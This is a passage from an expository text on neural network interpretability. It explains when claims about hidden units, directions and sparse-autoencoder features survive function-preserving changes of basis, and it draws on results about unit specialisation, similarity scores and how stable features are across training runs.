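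To check how often such scores would arise by chance, Abedsoltan and colleagues split each active unit's weights into those on the cluster-identifying inputs and those on the label-determining inputs. They then randomised the direction of each part separately, keeping its length. Across all their experiments and activations, on average at most 0.000025% of the randomised units counted as specialised. They randomised each trained network 5,000 times, and no randomised version had as high a percentage of specialised units as the trained network.

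This baseline does not rule out an effect of the optimiser, because every important direction in the main experiment lies along a single input and the networks trained with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. A second experiment addresses this concern by using 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, with means and label directions that do not lie along the input axes and are not perpendicular between clusters. There, 22% of active ReLU units were specialised, and 99.5% of those responded mainly to their own cluster. The specialised share was 75% for GELU, 75% for ReGLU and 40% for SwiGLU.

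In a third experiment, the label in each cluster depended on three directions instead of one. The share of units that specialised was 24% for ReLU, 71% for GELU, 95% for ReGLU and 63% for SwiGLU. The score here compares each weight vector with a four-dimensional subspace, so it shows whether a unit belongs to a cluster but not which direction within that subspace the unit represents.

### Does specialisation save data?

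Abedsoltan and colleagues also argue that specialised units let a network learn from fewer examples. They compared their networks with a recursive feature machine, a method that learns which input directions matter and uses the same ones for every prediction. With one or two clusters, the machine performed about as well as the networks. As the number of clusters grew, its advantage over a similar method without feature learning shrank, and the networks outperformed both.

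Fitting a separate recursive feature machine to each true cluster worked better still. The ReLU network's hidden activity contained much of the information needed to identify these clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues grouped the inputs by which hidden units contributed to the output, and fitted a separate predictor to each group. This worked nearly as well as using the true clusters, although they had to specify the number of clusters.

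Two theorems support the argument. The first covers a ReLU network trained by gradient flow from very small weights, with the same cubic rule applied to a different direction in each cluster. Early in training, every unit's weight vector turns towards the plane of one cluster, and which cluster depends on the unit's random starting direction. With $K$ clusters, $K\log(K/\delta)$ units are enough to cover all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 25 clusters and a probability of 95%, that is about 155 units. The theorem applies only while the output is still close to zero, so it does not predict how many units remain specialised at the end of training. In the main ReLU experiment, only 15.7% did.

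The second theorem concerns how much data is needed as the number of clusters, $K$, grows. A suitable two-layer ReLU network can reach vanishing error with a number of examples proportional to $K^7$, while no fixed power of $K$ is enough for recursive feature machines or a standard class of kernel methods. The proof constructs a network with specialised units, but the theorem is about the network that best fits the data under a limit on the size of its weights. It therefore shows that specialised units are sufficient for the advantage, but not that the best-fitting network has them or that gradient descent would find that network.

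Abedsoltan and colleagues also cite a contrasting 2025 result by Kawata and colleagues. Under its assumptions, a network with separate expert modules and a router learns the clusters with polynomial data and computation, while an ordinary network does not.

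## Which internal features can a trained network be said to hold?

Researchers often attach meanings to parts of a trained network. They may report that a unit detects cats, that a direction in a layer stands for the past tense, or that a layer separates animals from plants. Because many networks compute the same function, such a claim may describe the function or only one way of computing it. It describes the function only if it stays true under every rewrite of the network that leaves the function unchanged. A claim that fails this test may still be true of the network in which researchers found it, but it is no reason to expect the same thing in another network with the same outputs.

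### Deleting a unit from two equivalent networks

A common way to find out what a unit does is to set its activity to zero and watch the output. The teacher and the rotated student from the 45-degree example compute the same map, but if we delete the first hidden unit of each, the maps become

$$\text{teacher: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{student: } \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

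On the input $(1,2)$, the teacher's output changes from $(3,2)$ to $(0,2)$, and the student's output changes from $(3,2)$ to $(4.5,1.5)$. Someone who studied the teacher would conclude that unit 1 carries only the first input, while someone who studied the student would conclude that each unit carries a mixture of both inputs.

Deletion also ranks the units differently in the two networks. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, deleting one of the teacher's units causes an average squared error of 9 or 1, depending on the unit, while deleting either of the student's units causes an error of 5. These errors correctly describe the two sets of weights, but they are not determined by the function that both networks compute.

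We can make the deletions comparable by transforming them together with the layer. If multiplying the teacher's hidden activity by $P$ removes something, then multiplying the student's by $QPQ^{-1}$ removes the same thing, because

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QPQ^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2PW_1.$$

For the teacher's first unit, this operation removes the student's activity along $(0.71,\,0.71)$, which involves both student units. That direction is the student's hidden activity on the input $(1,0)$, so we can find it without knowing $Q$. In a sheared student we would also need the activity on $(0,1)$, because the operation must leave that activity unchanged.

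### What survives a change of basis

The table shows the results of the test for several kinds of claim. The first column of answers covers the changes of basis that a linear layer allows, the second covers a linear layer with the smallest possible weights, and the last covers a ReLU layer.

| Property of the hidden layer | Any invertible matrix | Rotations only | Reordering and positive rescaling |
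|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs produce the same activity | survives | survives | survives |
| Number of independent directions in the activity | survives | survives | survives |
| What a linear decoder can recover | survives | survives | survives |
| Distances and angles between activities | changes | survives | changes |
| Principal components of the activity | changes | survives | changes |
| Which inputs make a given unit positive | changes | changes | survives |
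| Effect of deleting a given unit | changes | changes | survives |
| Size of a single weight | changes | changes | changes |

Reordering the units in a ReLU layer doesn't change distances, so only rescaling the units can alter them. If we also require the smallest possible weights, that fixes each unit's scale, and therefore the distances.

Passing the test in this table is necessary but not always sufficient for a network to hold a feature, because some ways of rewriting a network without changing its function are not changes of basis. The hidden layer of the three-unit student with hidden activity $(6,7,5)$ responds to an input that does not affect the output. This is true in every basis of that layer, but the hidden layer of a two-unit network with the same function does not respond to that input.

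The answer also depends on which inputs have to keep their outputs. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe ReLU units as synchronised if they switch on for exactly the same training examples. If two units' sums $z_1$ and $z_2$ always have the same sign, then

$$\max(0,\,z_1+z_2) = \max(0,z_1) + \max(0,z_2),$$

so we can replace one unit with the sum of both and correct for it in the next layer. Each group of synchronised units behaves like a small linear layer on the training data, and contributes the square of its size to the count of free directions. Two groups of five units therefore have 50 free directions, between the 10 of an ordinary ReLU layer and the 100 of a linear one. New inputs may break the synchrony and with it the equivalence. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect exact synchrony to be common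 in real networks, but if two units differ on only a few examples, mixing them raises the error only slightly.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a vector for each token, or piece of text. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them, and the running totals are called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately, using hidden units that apply a nonlinear function.

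An attention head multiplies a token's vector $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, which usually shortens it, and then by an output matrix $W_O$. The head adds to token $i$ the sum

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_OW_Vx_j,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. No nonlinear function separates the two matrices, so they form a two-layer linear network, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that only their product affects the output. A head with 64 value units has $64^2 = 4{,}096$ free directions, and a claim that one of these units has a particular meaning fails the test. If two heads always attend to the same tokens on the training data, we can also mix units between them. Together they then have 16,384 free directions instead of 8,192.

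Attention is computed from the inner product of a query $W_Qx_i$ and a key $W_Kx_j$. We can multiply every query by an invertible matrix $A$ and every key by $(A^{-1})^\top$ without changing any of these products, so a query or key unit has no fixed meaning. Adding position information to the token vectors at the input does not restrict $A$.

Rotary position encoding restricts which changes of basis $A$ for the queries and keys leave attention scores unchanged. It rotates queries and keys two coordinates at a time, by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. $A$ must commute with all these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale within each pair. In a 64-unit head, this leaves $A$ with 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. The encoding therefore singles out pairs of coordinates, but not the individual coordinates within them.

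The residual stream is a different case because all layers share it. Every layer reads it through one matrix and writes to it through another, so we can change its basis without changing the network's function if we adjust all these matrices together. If the model also divides each vector by its length before a layer reads it, stretching the stream unevenly would change the function, but rotating it would not.

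| Part of the transformer | Changes that preserve the function | Free directions for width $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Values in a head | any invertible matrix | $n^2$ |
| Queries and keys, without rotary encoding | any invertible matrix | $n^2$ |
| Queries and keys, with rotary encoding | rotation and scale within each pair | $n$ |
| Residual stream, with division by length | rotations and one overall scale | $n(n-1)/2 + 1$ |
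| MLP units with ReLU | reordering and positive rescaling | $n$ |

Training can still favour particular coordinates of the residual stream. Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, so a model trained with it may develop unusual activity on some coordinates even though no layer needs those particular coordinates. We can look for this by comparing activity along the coordinates with activity along random directions. A systematic difference would be evidence about how the model was trained, since a copy of the model with a rotated residual stream could lack that difference and still produce the same text.

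### Models with the same predictions

In a linear network whose hidden layer is exactly as wide as the rank of its map, any two solutions differ by an invertible matrix. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a similar result for the last hidden layer of many nonlinear networks. Let $f(x)$ be the activity of that layer on input $x$, and let $g(y)$ be a vector that the model has learned for each possible answer $y$. The probability of an answer is

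$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

In the language model GPT-2, for example, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token.

Suppose two such models, marked with a prime and a star, always give the same probabilities. If we divide the probabilities of two answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, the sum in the denominator cancels. Taking logarithms gives

$$\big(g'(y_A)-g'(y_B)\big)\cdot f'(x) = \big(g^*(y_A)-g^*(y_B)\big)\cdot f^*(x).$$

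Each pair of answers contributes one such equation. If $f$ has $m$ entries, we choose $m$ pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, and make these vectors the columns of $L'$ and $L^*$. The equations combine into $L'^\top f'(x) = L^{*\top}f^*(x)$, so

$$f'(x) = A f^*(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^{*\top}.$$

The matrix $A$ is invertible and is the same for every input. The proof holds for any layers that compute $f$, however deep or nonlinear, but it requires at least $m+1$ answers. Ten classes are therefore enough for a last layer with nine units but not for one with ten. A language model usually has far more tokens than units.

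The predictions therefore determine what a linear decoder can recover from the last layer, but not the angles between that layer's vectors. People often use the cosines of these angles to judge how similar two texts are. But an invertible matrix can make perpendicular vectors nearly parallel, as in the student whose hidden activities were less than 6 degrees apart, so another model with the same predictions could give quite different cosines.

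Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem alone does not bound how far their last layers can differ when their predictions are only close. Roeder and colleagues report experiments in which the layers came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

### What similarity scores ignore

Researchers also compare hidden layers with numerical scores, and each is unaffected by a different set of rewrites. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of each layer's units so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The weights can compensate for any invertible matrix applied to either layer, so no change of basis affects the result.

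Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two similarity matrices. If $K_a$ and $K_b$ are these matrices after we subtract each unit's mean activity, the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_aK_b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(K_a^2)\operatorname{Tr}(K_b^2)}}.$$

Rotations leave a similarity matrix unchanged, and an overall scale cancels in the fraction, but uneven stretching affects the score. Unit matching pairs each unit with one unit of the other network and averages the correlations of the pairs. Reordering the units or rescaling them by positive factors does not change this average, but mixing them can.

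The table compares four students with the teacher from the 45-degree example, for uncorrelated inputs with mean zero and variance one. All four compute the teacher's map exactly.

| Student's hidden weight vectors | CCA | CKA | Unit matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,2)$, $(1,0)$: reordered, one unit rescaled | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| $(0.71,-0.71)$, $(0.71,0.71)$: rotated | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$: sheared | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
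| $(1,1)$, $(0,\,0.1)$: nearly identical activities | 1 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

A high similarity score is evidence only about properties that are preserved by the transformations that leave the score unchanged. Tian uses specialisation to explain why CCA can align ReLU networks that started from different weights. Several student units may match the same teacher unit, and a linear transformation can combine them and suppress the unaligned units. This may well be why CCA works there, but a high CCA score is not evidence that units match, because the rotated linear student has a perfect score and no aligned units.

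CCA can also ignore differences that matter. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison, an invertible matrix can usually turn its activity into any other pattern. The elephant that Braun and colleagues drew in a hidden layer would therefore get a perfect CCA score when compared with an ordinary solution of the same task.

### Choosing directions by their influence

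If a layer has no natural axes, we can still define some by a rule that gives the same answer in every basis. Bushnaq and colleagues propose such a rule, which they call the interaction basis. It uses two matrices:

$$G_h = \text{average of } hh^\top, \qquad G_o = \text{average of } J^\top J,$$

where $h$ is the hidden activity on an input and $J$ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to $h$. $G_h$ describes how the activity varies, and $G_o$ how strongly the output depends on each direction.

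The method first drops directions in which the activity does not vary and rescales the rest so that $G_h$ is the identity. Any two versions of the layer then differ at most by a rotation. To remove this rotation, the method turns the axes to the eigenvectors of $G_o$, the perpendicular directions that $G_o$ only stretches, and drops those with no influence on the output.

In the 45-degree example, with uncorrelated inputs of variance one, $G_h$ is the identity in both networks. The other matrix is

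$$\text{teacher: } G_o = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{student: } G_o = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the errors caused by deleting single units, and they differ between the networks. Both networks have eigenvalues 9 and 1, with eigenvectors that correspond to the first and second input, so the method finds the same two features in each, up to sign. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that a version of the method recovers singular directions in linear networks generally. If two eigenvalues are equal, the axes within their plane are not determined, as with the tied singular values in the canary and salmon dataset. The features in the interaction basis, like the axes that an L1 penalty selects, need not match the units of the network that labelled the data.

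An experimental follow-up, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), tested a version that measures influence on the next layer instead of the output. Its features mattered more to the computation than principal components did, and interacted more sparsely, in a transformer trained on modular addition and a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. In two language models, GPT-2 small and the much smaller Tinystories-1M, the interactions remained fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret than principal components.

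The method allows at most one feature per dimension of the layer. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that a network might instead have more features than dimensions, with only a few active at once, which is called superposition. The weak results on language models are compatible with superposition but do not establish it, because a wrong rule for choosing axes could also explain them.

### Choosing directions by sparsity

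A sparse autoencoder looks for features under the assumption of superposition. It re-expresses a layer's activity $h$ as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $z$ has many more entries than $h$, most of them zero on any one input, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that keeps them non-negative. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ resemble $h$. To keep $z$ sparse, some versions add an L1 penalty on its entries, while TopK versions keep only the $k$ largest. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the set of directions is called a dictionary.

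An ordinary linear autoencoder determines only a subspace, so sparsity is needed to select directions, much as in Thurstone's simple structure. Suppose a layer's activity is always a multiple of either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. A dictionary with two directions that uses one at a time must contain exactly these two. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees, the directions become $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(-0.71,0.71)$, and each is active on the same inputs as before. Rotation therefore preserves features of this kind, even though it changes what single units respond to. Stretching the layer can change which dictionary is best when the reconstruction is imperfect, because the error depends on lengths.

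Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which the data determine the whole dictionary. They suppose that every activity vector is a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ directions, the atoms, with positive strengths. Two further conditions matter:

- no combination of up to $2K$ atoms comes close to cancelling;
- every set of $K$ atoms occurs together, with sufficiently varied strengths.

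Any other dictionary that reproduces the activity exactly, meets the first condition and has the same $M$ and $K$ then contains the same atoms in a different order. No such dictionary can use fewer than $K$ features per input, and one with fewer than $M$ directions in total must use at least $2K$ features for some inputs.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a tree that usually stands next to a sidewalk. A single word for the pair would save space, but describing a tree alone would then require a second word that removes the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" cover all cases more concisely. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that real networks have atoms, so they derived predictions to test.

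### Agreement between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders often learn different features when they start from different random weights, so the data alone do not determine the features. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across different starts. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across starts than TopK autoencoders did. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a useful way to decompose the model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

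The percentages depend on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a common procedure, which matches two features if the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions exceeds 0.7. This means the directions, ignoring sign, must be less than about 45.6 degrees apart. In the plane, the two units of the rotated student would pass this test. The threshold is far stricter in hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular, but a match still does not mean that two features are the same.

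To find which features recur across training runs, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the residual stream of GPT-2. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features, but only to about 8%.

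The choice of autoencoder mattered too. At a similar sparsity, a version with ReLU and an L1 penalty had 81% stable and 0.3% unstable features. Its reconstruction captured 83% of the variance in the activity, compared with 89% for TopK. Agreement between runs therefore depends partly on the training method, and one can increase it by accepting a less accurate reconstruction.

Removing stable features also affected the language model more. Unstable features were active less than half as often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them, but this still had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on next-token predictions. Unstable features more often responded to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words.

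They suggest that many unstable features come from a free choice of basis. Within a run, the unstable directions occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, about 59–65% of the total compared with 80%. The subspace found in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well. This is modest evidence by itself, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures 60% of a vector's squared length on average. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier they trained to recognise unstable features by their directions, which did almost as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on.

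To show that the explanation can work, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, twenty lay in a single plane, and each example was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run, but a feature learned in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Training reproduced the plane but not the directions within it, just as in a linear hidden layer. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these data violate the no-cancellation condition that Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the experiment does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

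Peng and colleagues predict that a dictionary with too few directions finds the most common atoms first, provided it uses a suitable number of directions per input. A larger dictionary should keep those atoms and add rarer ones. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal components, the overlap was mostly zero and never more than 15%.

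These results are hard to explain if sparse features are arbitrary. But the remaining 30% is a large share, and persistence across sizes is not evidence that later layers use a feature. A readable description is even weaker evidence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred between runs, yet automatically written explanations of the features could still score highly.

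### What counts as a feature

Some of the disagreement about features is over what the word means. On a strict view, only properties that survive every function-preserving rewrite count as features. This prevents us from mistaking one network's arbitrary basis for a fact about the task, but many incompatible descriptions can pass the test. Suppose the inputs to the 45-degree teacher are always multiples of $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, equally often and with the same average squared length. A sparse dictionary of the hidden layer then contains those two directions, while the interaction basis contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, because the output depends on them to different degrees. If we rotate the layer, both sets of directions rotate with it and remain 45 degrees apart. We cannot use invariance to choose between them, because the dictionary describes how the inputs vary and the interaction basis describes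 what affects the output.

On a more permissive view, a direction is real if a particular network's activity varies along it and later layers respond to it, whatever the basis. This standard suits someone who wants to monitor or edit that network and does not care about other networks that compute the same function. It correctly excludes the ignored input of the three-unit student, which changes the hidden activity but not the output. But it is too loose within the subspace that a network uses. Adding a small amount of any direction in the teacher's hidden plane changes the output, so all of the infinitely many directions in that plane are equally real by this standard. Picking out a few of them requires a further assumption, such as sparsity, and the case for those features then depends on that assumption.

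Others treat single units as special where the architecture does. Because creases in the function usually reveal the boundaries of ReLU units, a claim about a unit in an MLP layer can pass the test that a claim about a value unit in an attention head fails. But a unit can be identifiable without having a simple meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues reject single units as the basis for interpretation because many respond to several unrelated things, and most of the active ReLU units that Abedsoltan and colleagues examined did not specialise in one cluster. The ReLU results support claims about where a unit switches on and how it affects the output, but finding out whether the inputs that switch it on have anything in common requires data.
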